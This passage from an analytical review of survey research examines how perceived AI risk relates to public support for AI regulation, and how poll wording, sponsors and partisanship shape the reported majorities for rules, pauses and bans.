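This doesn't prove that the effect had vanished. If the 2,991 people were split evenly among the four groups, each had about 750, and the margin of error on the difference between two groups was about 5 points. The follow-up would probably have detected the original 6.7-point effect but could easily have missed an effect half that size. In the meantime, Donald Trump had also won the US presidential election and Germany's government had collapsed, which gave people in both countries other things to think about.

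The other studies measured opinions within minutes or hours of the message. Battiston and colleagues cite research suggesting that information has longer-lasting effects than a statement that only brings an issue to mind. If so, the effects of the arguments at Harvard might last longer than those of a politician's speech, but Kestin and Soares didn't survey the audience again.

It is also unclear how people respond when they hear a message many times or hear the other side as well. Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement, which gave both the hopes and the fears, raised demand for government action by 4 points, more than half the effect of the pessimistic one, but made people less willing to sign a petition. Most people hear both sides about AI in ordinary life, so one-sided messages may have weaker effects there than these studies suggest.

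## How perceived risk relates to support for regulation

Campaigners who warn the public about AI usually hope that worried people will demand laws. Polls seem to support them, because concern about AI and support for regulating it are both high. The argument behind this hope has three premises:

1. People see AI as dangerous and unpredictable.
2. People who see AI this way want stricter rules than people who don't.
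3. They want stricter rules because they see AI this way.

A poll can measure whether people see AI as dangerous and whether worried and unworried people differ in their support for regulation, but neither finding would show that worry causes the difference. If it doesn't, frightening or reassuring people wouldn't change their demand for regulation.

The largest study of the question is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants came from online opt-in panels, with quotas for age, gender and education.

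### Many people see an opportunity and still want rules

Participants placed AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". In most of the seven countries, answers leaned toward opportunity, and participants in China were the most optimistic. The claim that people see AI as dangerous therefore fits the United States fairly well but doesn't hold everywhere.

The scale's midpoint is "neither an opportunity nor a risk", so people who see both great promise and great danger in AI, as many Americans do, cannot answer accurately.

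Seeing AI as dangerous is different from seeing it as unpredictable. The correlation between the two was only 0.21, so each accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. This fits risk psychologists' distinction between dread risk and unknown risk.

People in every country tended to agree that AI requires regulation. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement ranged from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China, which was also the most optimistic country. The question's agree-or-disagree format inflates support, and Chinese participants gave higher ratings than others throughout the survey. But fear of AI would not easily explain China's high support for regulation.

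### How the conjoint experiment works

Agreeing that AI "requires regulation" costs nothing and says little about what kind of regulation a person wants. Lundgren and Tallberg therefore ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Each participant compared nine pairs of invented proposals, three pairs each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. A computer randomly set three features of every proposal:

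- its purpose, which was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI
- who would develop it, either government authorities or technology firms
- whether it would apply nationally or internationally

Each result is a marginal mean, which is the share of proposals with a given feature that people chose, averaged over all the other features. People had to choose one proposal from each pair, so a feature that made no difference would score 50%. People chose about 56% of proposals to strengthen safety and about 44% of proposals to strengthen innovation. Safety proposals called for government rules as often as industry rules, so a preference for government can't explain the gap.

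The 12-point gap understates people's preference for safety. In about three of every seven pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so people couldn't choose between safety and innovation, and this pulls both marginal means toward 50%. In the other pairs, the gap must have been about 22 points (12.5 ÷ (4/7)), so people chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time.

The 61% is a marginal mean, which combines how many people have a preference with how consistently they act on it, so it doesn't show that 61% of people prefer safety. If 22% of participants always chose safety and the rest ignored the purpose, participants would still choose safety 61% of the time overall (22 + 78 ÷ 2).

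The gap between safety and innovation was about four times as large as the gap between government and industry, or between international and national rules. The safety-innovation gap was similar for the workplace, policing and warfare.

The experiment may have somewhat inflated the preference for safety. None of the proposals mentioned a downside, such as higher prices or slower medical research, and some people may think the purpose of regulation is safety. Lundgren and Tallberg tried to reduce this problem by describing both the benefits and the risks of AI before each set of choices. Careless answers, by contrast, would have made the gap smaller. About 39% of participants failed a demanding attention check, and the preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

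### Wanting rules and wanting safety first

Lundgren and Tallberg tested whether people who see AI as a risk are more likely to say that AI needs regulation, and whether they are more likely to put safety ahead of innovation.

The table shows how general support for regulation differed between groups that were alike on the other characteristics in the analysis.

| Comparison | Difference in support, on a scale of 1–7 |
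|---|---|
| Sees AI as a risk, not an opportunity | +0.63 |
| Sees AI as neither, not as an opportunity | −0.21 |
| High education, not low | +0.66 |
| High income, not low | +0.62 |
| Aged 65 or over, not 18–34 | +0.60 |
| Answered three factual questions about AI correctly | +0.26 |
| High trust in government, not low | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Left-wing, not centrist | +0.09 (not significant) |

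Seeing AI as a risk is about as strongly related to support for regulation as being well educated, well off or old. People who see AI as neither a risk nor an opportunity support regulation least, perhaps because they don't think AI is important enough to need rules.

Even people who saw AI as an opportunity supported regulation on average. For example, the model predicts a support score of 4.4, above the midpoint of 4, for a young British man who has low education, a low income and no job, knows little about AI and sees it as an opportunity. Most of these characteristics are associated with low support. If he saw AI as a risk, the predicted score would be 5.0.

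Without adjustment for other characteristics, the correlation between perceived risk and support for regulation was just 0.11, meaning that perceived risk accounted for about 1% of the variation in support. The correlation is low partly because support falls and then rises as perceived risk increases, and a correlation only measures how well a straight line fits. Another reason is probably that countries such as China combine optimism with high support. Willingness to give up some national sovereignty to solve global problems was a better predictor of support for regulation, with a correlation of 0.23.

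Perceived risk was more clearly related to prioritizing safety over innovation. The gap between safety and innovation was substantially larger among people who saw AI as a risk than among those who saw it as an opportunity. It was also larger among those who found AI's consequences unpredictable.

Lundgren and Tallberg add that the preference for safety is strongest among people who find AI "personally consequential". However, they compared people who expected AI to affect them badly with people who expected it to affect them well. The second group, which would include someone who expects AI to transform their life for the better, had the weaker preference.

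Educated and well-off participants were more likely than others to say that AI needs regulation, but their preference for safety over innovation was weaker. The gap between safety and innovation was 8.5 points smaller among people with a university-level education, a high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of the three. A large majority for regulation can therefore include many people who want a different kind of regulation than campaigners do.

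### Politics and trust in government

The weak results for ideology and trust are surprising, since the left and right usually disagree about regulation. They also seem to conflict with American polls. In the summer of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

The questions differ enough to explain this. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI requires regulation at all, and measured ideology with questions about incomes, public ownership and the duties of government. The American question was about the government's record, and Democrats had obvious reasons to rate a Republican administration poorly. Democrats and Republicans may largely agree on whether AI needs rules, even if they disagree about whether the government has done enough.

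The result for trust is less certain, because the margin of error allows an effect of up to nearly 0.3 points, about half the effect of perceived risk. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses an American survey from 2023, did find that people who trusted the government more were more in favour of regulation. The policies in that survey were much more drastic, including a ban on AI smarter than humans and a global ban on data centres big enough to train it. Someone could want AI regulated without trusting the government, but it would be odd to want a ban enforced by a government they had no faith in.

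That American study also found that perceived risk predicted support for slowing AI down and for banning advanced AI. It measured support for a ban using three statements, all in favour of a ban, so acquiescence bias could explain part of the link.

### Where the preference for safety is weak

| Country | Average support for regulation (1–7) | Gap between safety and innovation, in points |
|---|---|---|
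| Britain | 5.5 | 22 |
| Germany | 5.3 | 21 |
| United States | 5.4 | 17 |
| South Africa | 5.1 | 14 |
| Brazil | 5.3 | 9 |
| India | 4.8 | 3 |
| China | 5.6 | 1 |

Lundgren and Tallberg write that people in all seven countries prefer safety, but this is too strong because the results for China (p = 0.072) and India aren't statistically significant. Both become significant when the answers aren't weighted, but a one-point gap would hardly matter even if it were real.

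India's small gap may partly reflect poor data. More than half of the Indian participants failed the attention check, and the weighting counted some people about 17 times to make up for a shortage of less educated participants. Neither problem applies to China, where an above-average 69% passed the check and the weights were small.

Chinese participants favoured government rules over industry rules by 10 points, the largest such gap in any country, and national rules over international ones by 4 points. They seem to want the state to be in charge of AI without insisting that it put safety first. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India care more about economic growth through technology, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

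The most optimistic country has the smallest gap, which is some evidence that perceived risk and the preference for safety go together. But nothing in the country results suggests that people must see AI as a risk before they want it regulated.

### What the experiment can't show about causes

Because the computer set the purpose of each proposal at random, we know that changing "innovation" to "safety" causes people to choose a proposal more often. But participants already had their own perceptions of AI risk, and those who saw AI as risky differed from the others in many ways that could also affect their choices. The experiment therefore shows that seeing AI as risky is correlated with a stronger preference for safety, but does not show that it causes one.

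Lundgren and Tallberg nonetheless write that perceptions of risk "shape" preferences. They may be right, but at least three other explanations fit their results:

- Cautious people may see danger in most new things and want rules for most new things. Their caution would then explain both answers.
- People may see AI as dangerous because they think nobody is regulating it properly. A passenger who learns that an airline has no safety inspections has good reason to think its planes are riskier.
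- People who have just told a survey that AI is a risk may choose safety a few minutes later to be consistent.

Some direct evidence suggests that cautious people want stricter rules. *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight* (Vesely and Kim, 2024) analysed surveys of 2,864 people in Germany and Spain from September 2023. In both countries, people who said they generally avoid taking risks, in answer to a question that didn't mention AI, were more likely to support "much stricter" oversight of the safety of commercial AI research. The relationship is modest, with a difference of one standard deviation in willingness to take risks corresponding to a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation in support.

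A better test would be to change how risky AI seems to some people and measure whether their support for regulation changes. Experiments that show people messages about AI come closest, but a message that calls for government action can raise support for it without making anyone more afraid.

Following the same people over time would also help, provided that their answers are more than guesses. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people in the spring and summer of 2026 what effect AI would have on the country. Among those who answered both times, the correlation between the two answers was 0.64, so most people seem to have a fairly stable expectation that could influence what they want from the government.

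Over those months, the share of these people expecting a negative effect fell by 1.4 points, while the share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 3.4 points. Both changes are within the margin of error, so they don't show that the two moved in opposite directions. But opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose by 12.5 points, far more than chance could explain. People's views on an AI policy can evidently change a lot while their expectations of AI stay much the same. However, data centres are a special case, since people can oppose them without objecting to AI.

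### From fear of losing control to stricter rules

In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) tried to identify the steps between fear of AI and support for regulating it, using a phone survey of 1,506 people in Germany. The survey took place in June 2023, when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal.

The researchers used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box is a survey question. An arrow from one box to another means the answer to the first question helps predict the answer to the second. Each box also has a table that gives the probability of every answer, depending on the answers in the boxes that point to it. A program searched many arrangements of arrows for one that fitted the data well without being too complicated. The researchers repeated this search on 2,000 random resamples of the data and kept the arrows that appeared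 often enough.

In the resulting diagram, one arrow runs from fear that AI will become uncontrollable to judgement about whether the EU's rules are strict enough, and another runs from that judgement to support for legal requirements. No arrow runs directly from fear to support. Among people who thought the rules were not strict enough, 93% wanted legal requirements for AI, compared with 92% of those who found the rules appropriate, 88% of those who didn't know, and 73% of those who found them too strict.

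These figures make it possible to estimate support at each level of fear. Among people who strongly agreed that they feared uncontrollable AI, 48% found the rules not strict enough, 35% appropriate and 9% too strict, while 8% didn't know. Their expected support is therefore:

(0.48 × 93%) + (0.35 × 92%) + (0.09 × 73%) + (0.08 × 88%) ≈ 91%

The last column of the table repeats this calculation for each group.

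| "I fear AI will become uncontrollable" | Rules not strict enough | Want legal requirements (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 48% | 91% |
| Somewhat agree | 28% | 90% |
| Somewhat disagree | 14% | 89% |
| Strongly disagree | 17% | 88% |

Frightened people were about three times as likely as unworried people to think the rules were too weak, but hardly more likely to want legal requirements at all. One reason is that 90% of people overall wanted legal requirements, so support could not be much higher among the frightened. Fear of AI seems to distinguish people who want stricter rules from those content with moderate ones, more than it distinguishes supporters of regulation from opponents.

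Cremaschi and colleagues report that judgements about the rules explain 32.9% of the variance in support for legal requirements, while fear of uncontrollable AI explains 0.4%. The ranking is probably right, but 32.9% looks too high. Applying their formula to their table gives between 4% and 5%. Their percentages may be shares of the variation in the network's predictions, which is much smaller than the variation in people's answers.

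The arrows don't settle what causes what, either. The probability that a person is afraid and also finds the rules weak can be written in two ways:

P(afraid) × P(finds rules weak, if afraid) = P(finds rules weak) × P(afraid, if finds rules weak)

The left side corresponds to an arrow from fear to the judgement, and the right side to an arrow the other way. The two sides are equal, so data on these two questions alone can't show which direction is correct. Other questions in the network can sometimes help, and the researchers ruled out some arrows in advance, such as any from a person's opinions to their age. They accept that a survey from a single point in time can't establish causes.

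It is also doubtful that people were judging the rules themselves. About 77% had not heard of the EU's regulation, yet only 8% said they didn't know whether it was strict enough. Even if the interviewers described it first, many people must have formed an opinion within seconds. Some may have said "not strict enough" to express worry about AI. If so, the network contains two measures of the same worry rather than a step between fear of AI and views on policy.

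### Support among people who expect AI to do good

In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people whether they expect AI to be good for the country and whether they are content with what the government has done. If fear were the only reason to want regulation, those who expect AI to be good for the country should be content.

| Expected effect of AI on the United States | Share of adults | Government has done too little | Government has done too much |
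|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 7% | 43% | 4% |
| Somewhat positive | 11% | 47% | 8% |
| Equally positive and negative | 32% | 57% | 6% |
| Somewhat negative | 20% | 79% | 6% |
| Very negative | 22% | 83% | 12% |

(The other 9% weren't sure what effect AI would have.)

Pessimists are much more likely than optimists to want more regulation, as the argument predicts. But nearly half of the optimists also want more, and very few think there is already too much. The most optimistic group has only 84 people, so its figures could be off by about 14 points.

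About half of all demand for more regulation comes from people who don't expect AI to be bad for the country. The two pessimistic groups account for about 34 of the 65 percentage points who say the government has done too little (0.20 × 79 + 0.22 × 83). Even if expecting harm caused the whole difference between pessimists and optimists, and every pessimist became an optimist, about 50% would still want more regulation, down from 65%.

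Most heavy users of AI also want more regulation. In the summer survey, 63% of them said the government had done too little, compared with 71% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month. This is weaker evidence that people support regulation for reasons other than fear, because heavy users can be worried too. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an August 2026 survey in which half of Americans, and 48% of daily users, said they were worried about AI.

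People who are optimistic about AI can also worry about particular risks. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 69% of heavy users expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security, almost the same share as among people who never used it. But 29% of heavy users expected AI's overall effect to be negative, compared with 54% of non-users. Someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still want a law about what companies do with people's data.

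Some reasons for supporting regulation have little to do with feeling threatened. Vesely and Kim found more support for strict oversight among people who said they were willing to share with others without expecting anything in return. Perhaps these people are thinking of harm to others. In the seven-country survey, knowledge and education were also associated with greater support, even after the researchers accounted for perceived risk.

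Polls often can't detect reasons other than risk for supporting regulation because of how they phrase the options. Rutgers found that 59% of Americans wanted AI strictly regulated "because of its potential risks", while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Anyone who wanted strict rules for another reason, such as fairness to artists, had to choose the answer that cited risk.

### What unease adds to specific fears

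Unease about AI, a negative feeling that isn't tied to one stated harm, might lead people to support regulation in a way that specific fears don't. None of these studies measured the two separately and compared how well each predicts support. But several offer partial evidence, most of which suggests that broad worries matter more than narrow ones.

Vesely and Kim found that a specific expectation of harm went with slightly less support. People who thought AI would replace more of the workers in their own occupation were a little less likely to want strict safety oversight, although the result was only marginally significant in Spain. One explanation they offer is that people worried about jobs want laws about jobs, and may fear that a debate about safety would distract from them. General caution went with more support in the same surveys. (Expecting job losses isn't quite the same as fearing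 them, since some of these people may have been about to retire.)

The German network suggests the same thing. People who expected AI to spread misinformation were more likely to find the EU's rules too weak. In the network, though, this expectation doesn't help predict their view of the rules once you know how much they fear losing control of AI. Losing control is a stated harm, so this fear is more than pure unease, but it is broad enough to cover many different worries.

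In the seven-country survey, people who found AI's consequences hard to predict had a stronger preference for safety over innovation when choosing between two sets of rules. But they were very slightly less likely to agree that AI requires regulation (a correlation of −0.07). Perhaps some of them doubt that anyone can write sensible rules for something so hard to foresee.

This pattern may arise because people with a specific fear want a specific remedy, while people with a general sense that AI is getting out of hand will accept almost any rule that sounds protective. That would help explain why support for regulating AI is so broad. It would also mean that we can infer little from this support about which rules people want.

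Cremaschi and colleagues suggest that unease about AI often reflects anxiety about who governs it and how, as well as fear of the technology, though their survey didn't ask about this directly. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, which may be indirect evidence, since people are usually angry at someone. If much of the unease is a feeling that nobody responsible is in control, it already includes a wish for regulation, so it makes less sense to ask whether unease causes support for regulation.

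## Which rules people support, and how wording changes the answer

Two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI and 12% want less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports a survey from early October. The share wanting more had risen six points since December 2025. YouGov found in the spring that 75% said AI should be more regulated and 4% said less.

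The share of people who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress also rose, from 7% in December to 21% in October, though 61% chose inflation. Because people could pick five issues, this doesn't contradict the finding that few people base their vote on AI.

People who say they want "more regulation" of AI may have different rules in mind, from labels on AI-made pictures to a ban on superhuman AI. Even among people who told Navigator Research that they love AI, 57% wanted more regulation. To learn which rules people would accept, a pollster has to name a policy, and support then depends heavily on what the alternative is.

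### Slowing down or stopping

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 U.S. adults in AP-NORC's late-September poll thought so, while roughly a quarter said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Pew Research Center found almost the same majority in February (63%), but only 2% said "too slowly".

The answer options may explain that difference. Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did, but AP-NORC apparently made people without a view pick one of three answers. Most of them seem to have picked "about right" or "too slow", whose combined share was about 14 points higher than in Pew's survey. If so, very few people really want AI to go faster.

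People who think AI is moving too fast can still disagree about what to do. In a September Quinnipiac University poll that offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News also concluded that month that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

Yet a year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. That is about twice Quinnipiac's 30%, and support for stopping is unlikely to have halved during a year of growing alarm. The institute also found that nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. The two shares total well over 100%, so more than a third of adults must have supported both. People can evidently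 approve of a pause when someone proposes one and still prefer something milder.

### Standards, a ban or no rules

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research group that advocates AI safety rules, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. It published the results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
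| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| No local data centres or unregulated ones | 57% | 21% |
| No local data centres or regulated ones | 38% | 47% |
| Regulated local data centres or unregulated ones | 73% | 6% |

(The rest were unsure.)

Under the mandatory standards, companies would have to build protections against extreme risks into their most advanced models. With no regulation, only the users of AI would be responsible for illegal activity. The ban would outlaw building systems more powerful than today's until research shows they would be safe.

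Of these voters, 63% preferred the ban to no regulation, and 21% preferred it to standards. At least 42% (63 minus 21) therefore preferred a ban to no rules but not to standards. A campaigner could accurately cite the 63% as a majority for a ban, and an AI company could accurately cite the 66% from the same group of voters as a majority against one.

One-sided questions are weak because they leave out the alternative. If a pollster asks only whether people support a ban, each person has to imagine what would happen without it. Half of Americans told the Future of Life Institute that they expect companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards. Anyone who imagines that outcome will find a ban or a pause attractive, even if they would prefer another policy.

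The same effect appears in questions about data centres. Support for a ban fell by a third, from 57% to 38%, when the data centre on offer came with AI guardrails, even though the ban was worded identically in both questions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 61% opposed new data centres in their area that summer and 14% supported them, but its question was one-sided, so some of the 61% might accept a data centre on certain terms.

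The size of the drop is strange, though, because the guardrails didn't cover the usual local complaints, such as noise and electricity bills. They covered the safety, security and transparency of AI systems, and help for workers who need retraining. Some people may object to data centres because of AI itself, in which case rules for AI are a sensible answer. Others may have found the word "guardrails" reassuring.

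Forced choices can mislead too, when hardly anyone would defend one of the options, such as "no regulation". When the institute offered voluntary government review of advanced models as the alternative, respondents preferred required review by 65% to 22%. They preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Those are still large majorities, but the lead is about 40 points, compared with 70 against "no regulation". These questions are also closer to the choice politicians face.

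### What people would give up

In the question behind the AI Policy Institute's 78% result, the option for mandatory standards mentions two dangers they would address, bioweapons and AI that evades human control, but no costs (*AI Toplines*, 2026). For this result, the wording doesn't support the institute's claim that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached".

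The institute's highest figures come from statements that people could agree or disagree with, a format that encourages agreement. For example, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The statement gave people little reason to object, since it didn't explain how the switch would work or what it would cost. Another statement, which 84% agreed with, said both that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed, so people who agreed with only one of these claims had no good way to answer.

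Other questions in the same survey did include the critics' case:

| Proposal | Costs mentioned | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71% | 13% |
| Formal safety review before release | Red tape, slower innovation, too much government control | 65% | 19% |
| Government testing for national security risks | Slower AI development, too much government influence | 59% | 23% |
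| Shared safety standards with other countries | Slower progress while China continues, foreign influence | 55% | 26% |

Mentioning costs in general terms doesn't seem to reduce support much. Formal review got 65% support when its costs were listed, and required review got the same share when people were given a choice with no costs listed. The comparison is rough because the proposals differ and the questions that mentioned costs also gave the supporters' arguments.

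In September, 86% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so they may see slower development as a second benefit rather than a drawback. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports a more loaded question, in which 77% wanted businesses to get AI right even if progress is slower, rather than rush and risk mistakes.

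Losing ground to China is a more serious drawback of a slowdown, and it is President Trump's main argument against one. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% of adults, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, think it is extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Many people think the United States is already behind, with 36% saying China was more advanced and only 12% saying the United States was.

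The Associated Press found that about eight in ten adults think it is highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half say the same about competing with China. Respondents rated each goal separately, and the shares imply that at least a quarter rated both as highly important. We can't tell which goal those people would give up if they had to choose.

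Of the four questions, the one about shared international standards comes closest to making respondents choose, and it drew the least support, with a margin of about two to one. The institute's summary says that oversight leads by at least five to two in every framing, but it counts only the questions about federal oversight.

Even so, China may not be the reason for the lower figure, since some people dislike international cooperation whatever China does. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which voters split 51% to 49% between coordinating with other countries and acting independently. Rivalry with China can also be a reason to support rules. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 64% backed limits on sharing AI with adversary nations, with the strongest support among Republicans.

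None of these questions mentions anything people would have to give up, such as an extra $10 a month for a chatbot subscription or a two-year wait for a new medicine. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment also left out such sacrifices. A pollster could describe the same safety law to everyone and tell a random half exactly what they would give up. Until someone does that, the majorities for safety rules show only that people like the rules when they have to give up little or nothing for them.

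### Whether sponsors get the answers they want

If advocacy groups were inflating support for regulation, their polls should find more support than those by universities and news organisations. The table includes the Fox News poll, in which a Democratic and a Republican firm jointly surveyed 1,002 registered voters in May.

| Poll | Sponsor | What people judged | More or stricter rules | The opposite |
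|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | University | Independent safety standards, even if AI slows down | 86% | 9% |
| Fox News, in Balara | News channel | Protecting the public or promoting innovation | 80% | 19% |
| AI Policy Institute | Advocacy group | Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| YouGov | Polling firm | Whether AI should be more or less regulated | 75% | 4% |
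| Future of Life Institute | Advocacy group | Slow, heavily regulated development | Nearly 75% | – |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | University | Whether government has done too little or too much | 68% | 8% |

The figures from the two advocacy groups fall in the middle. The highest comes from a university, and the next highest from a channel whose audience is largely conservative. The questions differ too much to isolate the sponsor's effect, but campaigners clearly did not invent the support for regulation.

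A sponsor's views show more in how it groups and describes the results. The AI Policy Institute asked whether states should be allowed to regulate AI. Half of voters said yes, but only until Congress passes a federal law, 20% said yes without that condition, and 16% said no. The institute adds the first two groups and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. An industry group could just as correctly add the first and third and report that two-thirds would let a federal law replace the states' laws.

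Without the middle option, support for blocking state laws looks much higher. In a YouGov poll, 31% supported the federal government blocking states from passing their own AI laws, 40% opposed it and 30% weren't sure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulation, 15% wanted the states to and 33% were unsure. When so many people are unsure, a small change in wording can determine which side appears to have more support.

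In the institute's study, Democrats and Republicans agreed much more about moderate rules than about drastic ones. The gap between them was only 5 points on mandatory standards, but it was 17 points when the choice was between a ban and no regulation, with 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans choosing the ban. The institute calls partisan differences "negligible" and wrongly says the widest gap was 11 points, on export controls.

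The consumer-rights group Public Citizen (2026) goes further, telling lawmakers that voters overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and support "aggressive regulation or prohibition". That phrase combines a popular policy, regulation, with a much less popular one, prohibition. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that 61% supported research that involves AI. About 27% agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits, while half disagreed. These results are hard to reconcile with overwhelming opposition to AI's development, though they provide little evidence about attitudes to superhuman AI because the survey's description of AI included everyday examples such as film recommendations.

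The AI Policy Institute's opt-in sample is a separate problem, particularly for measuring young people's views. In its survey, 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. In Pew's probability panel that same month, the gap between adults under 30 and those 65 and over was only 4 points. But the Fox poll, which sampled randomly from a voter list, also found an age gap, with 66% of young voters putting protecting the public first, compared with 88% of the oldest group. So part of the gap in the AI Policy Institute's survey may exist because young registered voters differ from other young people.

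### Why people want rules from a government they don't trust

Most people want rules for AI, but most also doubt the government and companies that would have to write and enforce them. In February 2026, 67% of adults told Pew Research Center that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

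Trust in AI companies is especially low when pollsters ask about their leaders. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% said they had a lot.

People can doubt the government's ability to regulate AI and still want it to do so, because they may expect companies to do worse at regulating themselves. If 62% prefer government-led standards to company-led ones and 67% lack confidence in the government, at least 29% hold both views (62 + 67 − 100), assuming the two surveys describe the same public.

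Distrust of the government can be a reason to want more rules. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained to the Associated Press that the president's approach was to let AI companies "do whatever they want". Someone like her may have no confidence in the government because it does too little, while someone else may have none because they expect officials to write foolish rules. Both would give Pew the same answer, so the 67% doesn't show how many people would welcome stricter government regulation.

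The answers also depend on how pollsters ask about trust. In a Pew Research Center survey from March 2025, 47% had little or no trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 44% had at least some. On Pew's other question, 62% already lacked confidence in 2024, and opinion probably didn't improve and then worsen again within a year. The March survey also asked about the European Union and China, and people may judge "the U.S." more kindly than "the U.S. government", especially when they are comparing it with China.

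### Whom people would trust

Navigator Research asked people to pick the three entities they would most trust to regulate AI:

- independent experts outside government and the AI industry: 48%
- a new federal agency for AI, similar to the one that regulates food and drugs: 33%
- AI companies: 21%
- an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations: 21%
- none of those listed: 17%

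Each person could choose three entities, but no entity got a majority. Independent experts have an advantage because the category doesn't name specific people. A real panel would have named members, and somebody would have to appoint them. It also couldn't fine a company or stop a release unless the government, which people distrust, passed a law giving it that power.

This may help explain why Quinnipiac's question about "independent safety standards" got 86%, while the AI Policy Institute's question about government-led standards got 62%. The first let people imagine whichever independent body they liked. (The second also offered a rival policy, which would have lowered the figure anyway.)

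Fox's results don't necessarily contradict this distrust of the industry. Balara reports that 54% of voters think the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, slightly more than the 51% who say so of the federal government. But "responsibility" can mean a duty as well as a power, so some of these voters may want companies to answer for the harm they cause without wanting them to write the rules.

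### How the parties changed places

Republicans used to be the party with less confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the share of each party with little or no confidence:

| Little or no confidence in | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government, among Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| Government, among Democrats | 54% | 74% |
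| Companies, among Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| Companies, among Democrats | 59% | 65% |

The total for the government rose by only 5 points, because Democrats lost confidence while Republicans gained it. The obvious explanation is that the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys. The total for companies didn't change, but a 12-point gap opened between the parties where there had been almost none. Perhaps Democrats came to see the companies as allies of the new administration, though Pew didn't ask about that.

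Democrats' low trust in the US government to regulate AI doesn't extend to regulators in general. Tech Brew (2025) reports from Pew's surveys that 36% of Democrats trusted the US government to regulate AI effectively, while 54% trusted the European Union to do so. Republicans were more likely to trust the US government than the EU.

People therefore agree much more about what the rules should be than about who should make them. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports on a question asking whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled each of eight issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. The centre presents AI as relatively unpolarized because this 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, but it is still far larger than the 5-point gap on mandatory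 standards.

In an AP-NORC poll reported by Labow, 39% of respondents trusted neither party to handle AI, while 23% trusted Democrats more and 21% trusted Republicans more.

The parties may be moving apart on the pace of AI. YouGov (2026) reports that around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By late July the figures were 68% and 56%, so the gap had grown from 5 points to 12. If each poll included about 500 Republicans, their 10-point fall would be larger than chance usually produces. The fall came before the industry's September calls for a slowdown, so Trump's response to those calls can't have caused it.

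The parties are further apart on whether the government has done enough to regulate AI, but that gap hasn't grown. Between the spring and the summer, the share saying it had done too little rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Republicans can become more comfortable with the speed of AI and still think it needs more rules.
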